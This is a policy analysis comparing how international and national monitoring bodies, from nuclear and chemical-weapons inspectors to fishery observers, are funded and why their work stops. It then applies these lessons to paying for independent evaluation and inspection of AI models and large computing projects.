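When fee income fell, Alaska's fishery observers monitored fewer trips but kept working. At several other monitoring bodies, one missing payment or one vote stopped the work altogether. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Source of money | Who could stop it | What failed first | Length of the gap | What restored the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
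| Nuclear test stations | Members' dues | Large payers | Old equipment, such as a cable at Diego Garcia | 12 years for that cable | A repair backed by the United States and Britain |
| Nuclear safeguards, 2026 | Members' dues | United States, China | Cash | No general stoppage reported | Unclear |
| Chemical weapons inspections | Members' dues | United States | Cash | From December 2026 | Nothing yet |
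| UN human rights missions | Dues and gifts | Large payers and donors | Travel | From 2025 | Unclear |
| Weapons inspections in Iraq | Iraqi oil sales | Security Council | Access, then the mandate | Permanent | Nothing |
| OSCE monitors in Ukraine | Dues and gifts | Any of 57 states | Mandate | Permanent | Nothing |
| OSCE main budget | Members' dues | Any of 57 states | Agreement on a budget | Over four years | A fallback budget, then a deal |
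| North Korea panel | UN regular budget | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Mandate | 13 months until the next report | A team set up by 11 governments |
| Kenyan vessel tracking | Government, after a donor project | Government or supplier | Payment to the supplier | At least ten months | Supplier resumed service |
| English small-boat tracking | Boat owners and supplier | Supplier | Forwarding of data | At least ten months | New devices from another supplier |
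| New England herring monitors | Boats and government | Government | Money for administration | Since April 2023 | Nothing |
| Alaskan observers | Fee on landed fish | Congress | Share of trips monitored | Thinner coverage from 2025 | Partial recovery in 2026 |
| Pacific vessel tracking | Charges for access | Member governments | No failure reported | None | Not needed |

### Common causes

Bodies that ran out of money often resumed work, but none of those that lost their mandate got it back. War explains part of this difference, since it had driven out the inspectors in Iraq and the monitors in Ukraine before their mandates ended. The herring scheme is an exception among the bodies that ran out of money, because for more than three years the government has lacked the funds to run it.

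In most of the failures, one government or company was able to stop the work. The risk is greatest where many parties must all agree. If each of the OSCE's 57 states had an independent 1 per cent chance of blocking a mission's renewal each year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^57, or about 44 per cent. With five veto holders, as on the Security Council, the chance is about 5 per cent a year, but it rises to about 40 per cent over ten yearly renewals. Real governments don't act independently, and most of the 57 would never block a mission, so nearly all the risk comes from a few of them. Still, a mandate that needs renewing every year is fragile even when each member supports it 99 per cent of the time.

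The missing item was often cheap compared with the work that depended on it, as with Kenya's tracking subscription and the administration of the herring scheme. An inspection needs a legal right of access, trained staff, working equipment and somebody to act on the results. A body that lacks any one of these can waste the money it spends on the others.

Donors often paid for equipment and left others to cover the operating costs. The test-ban network has the reverse problem: its members' dues keep the stations running, but equipment replacement is falling behind. Both problems come from funding one kind of cost and assuming that the other will be covered without a plan.

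### Payers who cannot pay and payers who will not

In early 2026 the United States owed the UN's regular budget about $2.2 billion for 2025 and 2026, roughly 95 per cent of all unpaid dues. Venezuela, after years of economic collapse and financial sanctions, owed the second-largest sum, $38 million for 2025. These figures come from a briefing for a student conference, *Strengthening Fair and Efficient Funding of UN Activity* (Huseynli, 2026), which is not the strongest source, but they fit India's later statement that one state owed over 90 per cent of the arrears.

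The United States can afford its dues, but that alone doesn't prove it is withholding them to gain influence, since some of its past delays came from mismatched financial years or a missed deadline. Selective payment is better evidence of intent, because a government that was only short of cash would have less reason to choose between programmes. In 2002 the Bush administration held back only the part of its test-ban dues meant for on-site inspections. In 2026, according to Huseynli, the United States indicated that it would pay about $160 million towards active peacekeeping missions but nothing for international tribunals.

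Member states have long withheld money from the UN, partly because it sometimes works. In the 1960s France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Congo and Sinai, arguing that the Security Council had not authorised it. The Reagan administration withheld dues in the 1980s while demanding zero real growth in UN budgets, and large contributors later imposed that limit across much of the UN system.

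A payer that is struggling to pay needs more time, perhaps with an instalment plan. But one that withholds money to gain influence will use any extra time to keep up the pressure, so a body can protect itself only by needing that payer's money less.

### Research on how organisations end

International organisations often close, although political scientists long assumed that they almost never did. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Of these, 218 (39 per cent) had ended by 2015, at an average age of 23. Successors replaced 61, members dissolved 58, 48 fell out of use, and 40 merged with or joined another organisation. Only four closed because their founding treaty expired.

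The last figure need not conflict with the cases in the table, where expired mandates did so much damage, because the study leaves out bodies that other organisations created, such as the UN's inspectors for Iraq and its North Korea panel. Earlier research, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites, found that such bodies ended at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992. The overall rate of 39 per cent therefore probably understates the risk for a monitoring body that depends on a parent organisation.

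Survival also varies with purpose. At any given age, she estimates, security organisations (including disarmament bodies) had about an 80 per cent higher risk of ending without a successor than economic ones, while technical and scientific organisations had about half the risk of economic ones. A monitoring body such as the CTBTO uses technical methods for a security purpose, so it is unclear which rate applies. Its prospects may improve if governments come to see it mainly as a source of earthquake data.

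Organisations with more members also lasted longer, though this may be because successful organisations attract more members. The risk of closure fell after the first 30 years and levelled off at about 50 years. Gowan (2025) applies these findings to the UN, which is old and has universal membership, and expects its technical agencies to fare better than highly political bodies such as the Security Council. The Loop's *Trump’s ‘America First’ approach has targeted international institutions* similarly concludes that large, highly institutionalised organisations are difficult to disband, but adds that their survival is little evidence of whether they can solve the world's problems.

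Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) argues in *What kills international organisations?* that wars and other outside shocks were a leading cause of closure. Between 1939 and 1949 organisations closed at a rate of 27 per cent a decade, compared with 6 per cent between 1979 and 1988. Technical organisations had their worst period during the Great Depression. She thinks an acute lack of money could explain this but did not test it. Neither of her studies measured budgets, partly because comparing nineteenth-century budgets with modern ones would mean little, so the studies cannot show which funding designs help an organisation survive.

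Many organisations stay open without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 organisations set up to promote free trade, using data from 1948 to 2013. It counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as their size and distance from each other would predict. About 52 per cent were alive and 10 per cent were dead. The other 38 per cent were "zombies", which were still somewhat active but whose members traded less than predicted.

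Organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had the authority to act and if their headquarters were in an attractive city. Gray measured attractiveness by the hardship allowance that the US State Department pays its employees there, assuming that pleasant cities attract better staff. Trade is an indirect measure of whether an organisation is alive, and it can fall for reasons that no secretariat controls. For a monitoring body, the number of inspections or the share of stations sending data would be a fairer measure.

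She also observed that members of dying organisations stop paying their dues and send less senior delegates to meetings. This makes it hard to know whether an organisation died for lack of money, because governments that had lost interest in it would probably have stopped paying anyway. A better funding design can help a body whose members still want its work much more than one they have abandoned.

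Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, recommends telling these situations apart by comparing an organisation's meetings and output with its own past, then asking whether governments don't want the work or the staff lack the means to do it. Members of the OPCW voted to return to 241 inspections in 2027, so its pause in December 2026 looks like a lack of means, which more money could solve. More money could not solve the problem of the mission in Ukraine, which had both money and staff but lost the consent of a state it needed.

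Gray also warns against closing an inactive organisation too quickly. One that keeps its legal authority and a small staff can restart cheaply when politics change. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation lost its main purpose as Marshall Plan aid wound down in the 1950s, but its members kept meeting and turned it into the OECD in 1961. The UN's inspectors for Iraq were also ready when Iraq admitted them in 2002.

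A large member's formal departure may do less harm than expected. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that, from 1815 to 2014, single withdrawals generally did not affect whether an organisation ended, although the risk rose with the share of members that left. A body may even find it easier to cover a withdrawal than a default. If a member with a 22 per cent share leaves, the others can cover the whole budget by paying 28 per cent more. But when a member stays and withholds payment, its share remains on the books and nobody else has a duty to pay it.

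The political scientist Erin Graham argues in *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) that compulsory dues leave spending decisions to the members as a group, whereas earmarked gifts let each donor make its own arrangement with the staff. Her 2023 book, *Transforming International Institutions*, traces how UN rules came to permit more such gifts. This work is more about who controls an organisation than whether it survives, and most of the evidence comes from one family of organisations, but it helps explain why the IAEA's largest donors prefer gifts to higher dues.

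### Caps on one payer and loss of vote

A cap on any member's share limits how much of the budget that member can withhold. Under the UN's 22 per cent cap, one member's failure to pay can remove at most 2.6 months of funding a year. A 10 per cent cap would reduce that to 1.2 months.

The UN capped any one member's share of the budget at 25 per cent until 2000, when members lowered the cap to 22 per cent under pressure from the US Congress. This cut the American bill, but the US share was still large enough to cause a cash crisis when the United States stopped paying.

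A much lower cap would protect the organisation better, but other members would have to make up the difference. At the IAEA, the United States and China together account for 45 per cent of the budget. If members capped each of them at 10 per cent, the rest would have to provide 80 per cent instead of 55, and their bills would rise by 45 per cent. Many would refuse, and some of those that agreed might struggle to pay.

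Critics of the UN's ceiling want to abolish it so that the United States would owe a share closer to its capacity to pay. Huseynli suggests that abolition could also make the country lose its vote sooner, because its arrears would grow faster. That seems mistaken, except perhaps during the transition, because the rule compares a state's arrears with its own dues for the previous two years, and a larger share would soon raise both. A larger share would also increase the amount that one government could withhold.

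Taking away a debtor's vote costs the organisation nothing and gives a government that values its vote a reason to pay. Venezuela lost its vote in the General Assembly over its arrears, while the United States, which owed far more, still had its vote in early 2026. The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to let a state keep its vote if it cannot pay for reasons beyond its control.

Reformers have proposed shortening the two-year limit on arrears to one year, or charging interest. At 5 per cent a year, a $700 million bill paid eight months late would grow by about $23 million. That might persuade a finance ministry to pay earlier, but it would have little effect on a government withholding money for political reasons, which could refuse to pay the interest as well.

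### Reserves and savings

If a body's members leave a yearly shortfall of G and its working capital fund holds R, the fund lasts 12R/G months, as long as the shortfall builds up evenly. For the OPCW in 2026, a fund of €8 million and a shortfall of about €20 million give 4.8 months.

In practice the OPCW's reserve lasted only about five weeks, because the organisation first spent the dues it had received and then had to pay for everything from the reserve. The total is the same in both calculations, since €8 million covers 40 per cent of a €20 million gap.

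A body can calculate the reserve it needs from the share of its budget that might arrive late. The table shows this reserve as a percentage of one year's budget.

| Share of budget withheld | Reserve for 6 months | Reserve for 12 months | Reserve for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 22% | 11% | 22% | 44% |
| 45% | 22.5% | 45% | 90% |

The last column matters because a two-year limit on arrears has no effect until a member is two years behind. A body would need almost half a year's budget in reserve to keep working until a member that pays 22 per cent of its budget faced losing its vote. A body as small as the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit could hold that reserve far more easily than the OPCW could.

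A larger reserve could make it less embarrassing for a payer to withhold money, because no inspections would visibly stop. But it would also weaken the payer's bargaining position until the reserve ran out. That probably matters more for a monitoring body, since missed inspections are hard to make up later. The main weakness of a reserve is still that the largest payer usually has to contribute the most to it.

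Letting a body keep its cash surpluses helps it build savings without asking for new money. The UN's new rule on refunds is more modest, but it may matter more for peacekeeping than for the regular budget. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called the change critical for keeping peacekeeping missions running. Arrears across the UN's main budgets exceeded $6.5 billion at the time.

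Real surpluses are an unreliable source of money, and letting a body keep them gives its managers a reason to underspend, which they can easily do by cancelling inspections. Members could reduce this problem by limiting how much the body may keep and releasing the money only if inspectors completed the year's planned work.

Ring-fenced replacement funds hold savings that a body may spend only on new equipment. They are most useful when many items wear out at once. Suppose 72 stations cost $1 million each to replace and all wear out after 15 years. Ignoring inflation and interest, members could set aside $4.8 million a year instead of paying $72 million at once.

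The CTBTO has a Capital Investment Fund but still has a backlog. During 2025, the CTBTO took 18 urgent procurement actions while dealing with maintenance problems. Urgent purchases are often more expensive than planned ones, and a monitoring station may send no data while it waits for them. The fund can prevent these purchases and data gaps only if members pay in enough each year.

The other danger is that the money will be spent on something else. In the example, the account would hold $48 million after ten years, before the body had replaced any stations. Members facing a cash crisis would be tempted to use it, just as the Security Council found other uses for money set aside for the Iraq inspectors. A fund is safer if changing its purpose takes a larger majority than passing an ordinary budget. Even then, a body that cannot pay its staff this month has a strong reason to borrow from money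 it won't need for five years.

### Fees that people pay to reach a market

The European Commission of the Danube, founded in 1856 to keep the lower river open to shipping, could charge tolls to vessels using the river. The Austro-Prussian war brought the Commission close to bankruptcy in 1866. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, it raised money by issuing bonds secured on the tolls. Private loans also kept it solvent in the 1930s, when the Depression sharply reduced trade on the river.

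The Danube Commission could borrow partly because it controlled its own income. A ship that needed the river had to pay the toll, and a tuna boat in the Pacific has to pay for registration for much the same reason. A lender has little reason to accept a member state's unpaid dues as security when nobody can force that state to pay. Having its own income can therefore also let a monitoring body borrow, which reduces the reserve it needs.

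Tolls protected the Danube Commission against poor trade, but not against powerful states that wanted to control the river themselves. Germany withdrew in 1936 and declared the commission dissolved in 1940. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union blocked Western proposals to restore free navigation under a revised commission.

Fee income also shrinks when users leave, and raising fees to make up the loss may drive out more. Fee funding works best where users have no alternative, which is also where a government or regulator could most easily overcharge them.

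### A budget for when nobody agrees

The OSCE's fallback budget, which carried it through more than four years of deadlock, is the clearest success among the designs in the table.

Its weakness is that it rewards members who want cuts. At 3 per cent inflation, a government can get a 10 per cent cut in real terms in about three and a half years by blocking agreement.

Members could remove that advantage by raising the fallback budget in line with prices. Governments that liked the existing budget would then have a reason to resist changes, and outdated programmes might last longer. For a monitoring body this is probably the smaller risk, because the rule it monitors stays in force whether or not members agree on a budget.

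A mandate could have a similar safeguard if it continued until members voted to end it, as the mandate of the UN's inspectors for Iraq did. But opponents of a new body would see that this would make it much harder to end, and might refuse to create it.

### Living from an endowment

An endowment can pay for permanent work if the body spends only what the investments earn above inflation. To cover a yearly cost C at a real return r, the endowment needs capital of C/r. At a real return of 3 per cent, an endowment covering the CTBTO's 2026 budget of $139.3 million would need about $4.6 billion, or 33 times that budget.

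| Real return | Capital needed for $139.3 million a year |
|---|---|
| 2% | $7.0 billion |
| 3% | $4.6 billion |
| 4% | $3.5 billion |

The formula applies when costs rise only with inflation. If they rise faster than inflation by g each year, the capital needed is C/(r − g). With a 3 per cent return and costs growing 1 percentage point faster than inflation, the CTBTO would need $7.0 billion instead of $4.6 billion. Extra inspection sites or rising salaries could easily cause that much growth.

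Poor markets are the other risk. If the $4.6 billion fund lost a fifth of its value, spending 3 per cent of what remained would provide about $111 million, leaving the CTBTO $28 million short. It could keep spending the full amount for a few years, but it would be using up capital it needs for later years.

The Crop Trust, founded in 2004, uses an endowment to cover a similar permanent cost. It supports genebanks, which store seeds and other plant material for breeders and farmers. A genebank that loses power or staff may lose varieties that nobody can replace, so it too needs money every year. In 2018 the Crop Trust agreed to pay the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines $1.4 million a year in perpetuity for its rice collection. At a 3 per cent real return, this requires about $47 million of capital.

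The Crop Trust has been slow to raise its capital. In the early 2020s, almost two decades after its founding, it had an endowment of roughly $300 million, against a target of $850 million. At 3 per cent a year, $300 million provides about $9 million, while the full target would provide $25.5 million. The genebanks therefore still relied on yearly grants for much of their running costs.

A monitoring body would probably find fundraising even harder, because its inspectors may one day accuse a donor or its ally, while few governments have reason to fear a seed collection. The CTBTO would also need more than five times the Crop Trust's target. Finance ministries could reasonably object to paying 33 years of dues in advance when they can pay annually and stop if the organisation fails.

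An endowment becomes more realistic if it covers only part of the work. At a 3 per cent return, an endowment of about $780 million would earn enough each year to cover the $23.5 million that the CTBTO spent from its Capital Investment Fund in 2025. $780 million is still a large sum, but it would pay for the kind of cost that members find easiest to postpone.

### Whether secure money protects poor performance

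Governments have good reason to worry about guaranteeing money to an organisation that may perform badly. The Iraq inspectors' account paid for a team that did no inspections in the country for more than four years after March 2003. At the 2005 rate of $1 million a month, that came to about $50 million. Some of the team's work may have been useful, but it would probably have had to justify itself sooner if it had needed to ask for new money each year.

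Staff also have an interest in keeping their organisation running. In a talk at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Gray described how many economic organisations had widened their scope to attract outside money. A wider scope can be useful, as with the test-ban network's tsunami data, or it can distract staff from the job that members gave them. Gray also points out that an organisation with plenty of meetings and reports may still achieve little.

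The objection is weaker than it looks when applied to reserves and cash-backed refunds. Members can still vote for a smaller budget, dismiss the director or close the body, but one large payer can no longer impose a cut that the others have not agreed to. A large payer's arrears also do little to punish bad work in particular, because managers short of cash cut whatever is easiest to cancel.

Gray found that organisations with more independent staff were more likely to be alive, which gives some support for loosening members' control. But governments may have given more freedom to organisations that already worked well, so independence may not improve a bad one.

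Longer budgets with a fixed review could give members control without a yearly crisis. Members might approve money for five years and, before the fourth year ends, have outside experts compare the inspections carried out with those planned. If the results were poor, a majority could then cut the next budget. But many governments approve their own spending one year at a time and cannot easily bind a later legislature.

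An endowment that covers every cost is much harder to defend, because members could lose their influence for decades. A smaller endowment could pay only for what a body needs to restart, such as data links, records and a core of trained staff. If those costs came to 30 per cent of the CTBTO's budget, the endowment would need to be about $1.4 billion at a 3 per cent return. Members would still decide how much monitoring to fund beyond that minimum, and a dispute over dues would no longer force the organisation to rebuild from nothing.

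## Who would pay to monitor large computing projects

No organisation yet inspects data centres and chip clusters the way the IAEA inspects reactors. The closest equivalents are a few institutes, nonprofits and firms that test AI models for dangerous abilities, whereas a body monitoring computing projects would check how many chips a site has and what its operator uses them for. The two jobs overlap while a company is training a model. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The funding of model testing is therefore the best available guide to who might pay to monitor computing projects.

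### Institutes on government budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release. The government promised it another £120 million in the October 2026 budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the budget also gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Neither report gives the period that the institute's money covers. It would come to £40 million a year over three years, or £24 million a year over five. The institute is part of a government department and was not created by a law, so a minister could shrink or close it without asking Parliament to repeal one.

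Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, and the money has to come from a yearly spending bill. The Senate committee's version for 2027 totals $81 billion and also has to cover NASA, the Justice Department and preparations for the 2030 census, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, which would be about one dollar in 8,000 of a bill that size, so few members of Congress would notice if it were removed.

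Congress still had not settled its overall spending totals for 2027 as a shutdown deadline approached, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The 2025 shutdown delayed the plan for Alaska's fisheries observers, even though the fleet's fees pay for most of their work.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It depends on the EU budget, which governments agree in seven-year frameworks. Its funding is therefore planned further ahead than CAISI's, although the current framework ends in 2027.

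The EU already charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for supervision under the Digital Services Act. The fee is capped at 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide net income. The AI Act of 2024 has no similar fee for the AI Office, and a new one should avoid the platform fee's problems. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The cap also means a platform with no profit pays nothing. An AI company that spends all its revenue on chips could report losses for years while running one of the world's largest clusters, so a charge based on computing capacity would make more sense.

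### Laws that make developers hire an auditor

A legislature can avoid much of the cost of oversight by making developers pay for it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places an AI oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already charges its running costs to the banks and insurers it supervises, and the same method would suit the AI office. But there are far fewer large AI developers than banks. If five split the bill equally, each would pay 20 per cent, close to the American share of the UN budget. Unlike the UN, New York could penalise a company that did not pay.

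Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large developers from 2028. Under such a requirement, the developer normally hires and pays the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. In California, AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers. A register is cheap to run and can exclude unqualified firms, but it leaves an honest auditor with no source of income other than the developers.

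A draft federal bill from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would let large developers pay their outside evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI* reports. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

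Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which is behind the bill, would have developers hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework also recommended funding mechanisms that keep evaluators free of conflicts of interest, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* reports. A rule against paying for favourable findings addresses only part of that problem, because evaluators still depend on developers for their next contract. The bill is an early, private draft, so its terms may change.

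Even if developers pay for every evaluation, the Commerce Department would need its own staff to register evaluators, read their warnings and ask a federal judge to stop a dangerous model. New England's herring scheme stopped because the government could not afford this kind of administrative work. The draft bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so an underfunded federal scheme could displace state audits that were working.

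### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

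The accord leaves each company to find its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Avani Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI audits, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Her firm would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

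It is also undecided who would pay. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the evaluators need "a viable business model", according to a repost in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. A company that has signed the accord can choose a cheap, narrow review one year and cancel it the next without breaking any law. An interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The group could consider funding but is not required to.

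### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is about $200 million a year each, although only part of it may go towards evaluating Anthropic.

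Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, but says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to the company's June framework. Neither kind of funding is available yet at the scale needed. Direct payment is therefore a reasonable way to start quickly, but Anthropic has set no date for replacing it.

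More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. They asked that no payment depend on the findings and that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine, but they did not ask companies to stop paying evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so it appears to fail the second test. But Accenture has yearly revenue of around $70 billion and could lose the evaluation contract without much trouble. A small nonprofit that depended on one AI company for half its income might find it harder to publish an unwelcome report.

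METR avoids both problems by using its own money. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially.

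METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also has to keep raising money from other sources.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. That is long enough to investigate a few questions about a training run. A rule that limits computing projects would need monitoring to continue after that, but OpenAI has said only that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

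Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor that hopes to be bought has a reason to please the buyer, even if it never charges the buyer for its work.

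### The credit-rating comparison

Companies that sell bonds usually pay an agency to rate how safe the bonds are, so the agency's customer is the company it judges. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top rating to large numbers of mortgage securities that later failed. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this payment arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

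Letting banks choose their rating agency did as much damage as having them pay for the rating. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly choose their own reviewers. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a further conflict of interest at Enron, because it earned millions in consulting fees from the company while auditing its accounts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the Enron case to argue that financial dependence undermines oversight.

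One argument for industry funding is that almost every listed company pays its own auditor, and most audited accounts are reasonably reliable. Desai attributes this reliability to decades of standards on competence, independence and quality review. Auditors can also lose their licences or face lawsuits. AI evaluators have no comparable standards yet, so financial auditing is better evidence of what industry-funded AI evaluation could become than of how it works now.

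An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, gives more direct evidence. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under these rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The new rules were introduced together, so it is hard to tell how much the central pool contributed on its own.

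Rechecking matters for computing projects because much of what inspectors would measure is physical. A second team can recount the chips in a building or compare its electricity use with the operator's declaration. Nobody could recheck a credit rating this way, because it was a forecast about mortgages that had not yet defaulted. Judging whether an AI model might deceive its developers is also partly a matter of opinion. Industry money is therefore probably less dangerous for monitoring computing projects than for evaluating models, as long as someone outside the industry pays for the recheck.

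### A regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the government's Securities and Exchange Commission. It gets most of its income from fees paid by the firms it regulates. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join, so a firm that stops paying risks losing its business. FINRA also has an investment portfolio, which grew out of its predecessor's sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange and has helped cover its costs in years when they exceeded its income.

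In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for advanced AI. Companies would submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of operating in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template. Nguyen and colleagues say the financing is still undefined.

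FINRA addresses the conflict of interest by having its public governors outnumber the industry's representatives, so that the industry can't outvote them. This does less to prevent what Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift", in which the public members acquire interests that move the board away from public priorities. For instance, a retired official who hopes to advise an AI company may count as a public governor.

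Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work according to who can safely pay for it. Only money from outside the industry would fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. They do not name a source for the outside money or estimate the system's annual cost. A body monitoring computing projects could use the same division. Taxpayers could fund the work of deciding how large a cluster must be before it needs inspection, since companies would gain most from influencing that decision. The cost would be modest because the work takes only a small expert staff.

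They also want agreements to pair several years of funding with access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. A paid evaluator can do very little without access. None of the new assessors at OpenAI can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Similarly, the mission in Ukraine still had staff and money when Russia ended its mandate.

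### A common fund for assessors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a shared fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, who would rotate between companies after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie calculated in 2025 that this would be between $10 million and $50 million for each of the top companies.

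Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages between four and 20 times as much a year. The comparison is loose, because that money will build capacity for the field as well as pay for evaluations. It still suggests that a large AI company could afford the pooled contribution, but may find it harder to give up control over who does the work.

Linking payments to capital spending makes the fund grow with the industry, but new construction is a poor measure of the monitoring needed. If a company halved its construction, its payment would fall by half while every data centre it had already built continued to operate. A charge on installed computing capacity would match the monitoring workload more closely. However, the inspectors would then be measuring the capacity that determined their own income, so someone independent would need to check their figures.

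| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays the examiner | Whether a company can stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, subject to the contract |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer, from a federal register | Developer, if it wishes | Yes, if the evaluator has other money |
| FINRA-style body | The body | The body, presumably from industry fees | Not once membership is compulsory |
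| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | The fund | Yes, while contributions are voluntary |

Koivula and Tlaie's fund protects assessors from the companies better than direct contracts do, but a voluntary fund could lose much of its income if one large company left. Legislation could prevent this by making contributions compulsory, as it does for Alaska's fishing fleet.

### Paying for an international agency

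An industry-funded American regulator would have little authority over data centres in China. Nguyen and colleagues expect even allied governments to be reluctant to accept it as a judge of international standards. Several researchers have therefore proposed an agency that states would own jointly.

Haydn Belfield's proposed agency is modelled on the IAEA. States without a certified system for regulating advanced AI could not import advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join. The threat of losing those imports could also make them pay their dues, much as Pacific tuna boats pay to stay on the register. It would work least well on the United States, which designs most of the leading chips and would probably be the agency's largest contributor.

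The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement with broader coverage. It would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about as many as two standard servers hold. An agency with that threshold would have to track far more equipment than one that monitored only the largest data centres. The institute accepts that its agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Those costs would be far larger than the inspectors' salaries, so governments that had accepted them could easily afford the agency, but they might still not pay on time. The United States fell behind on its dues to the OPCW in 2026, even though it could easily afford them.

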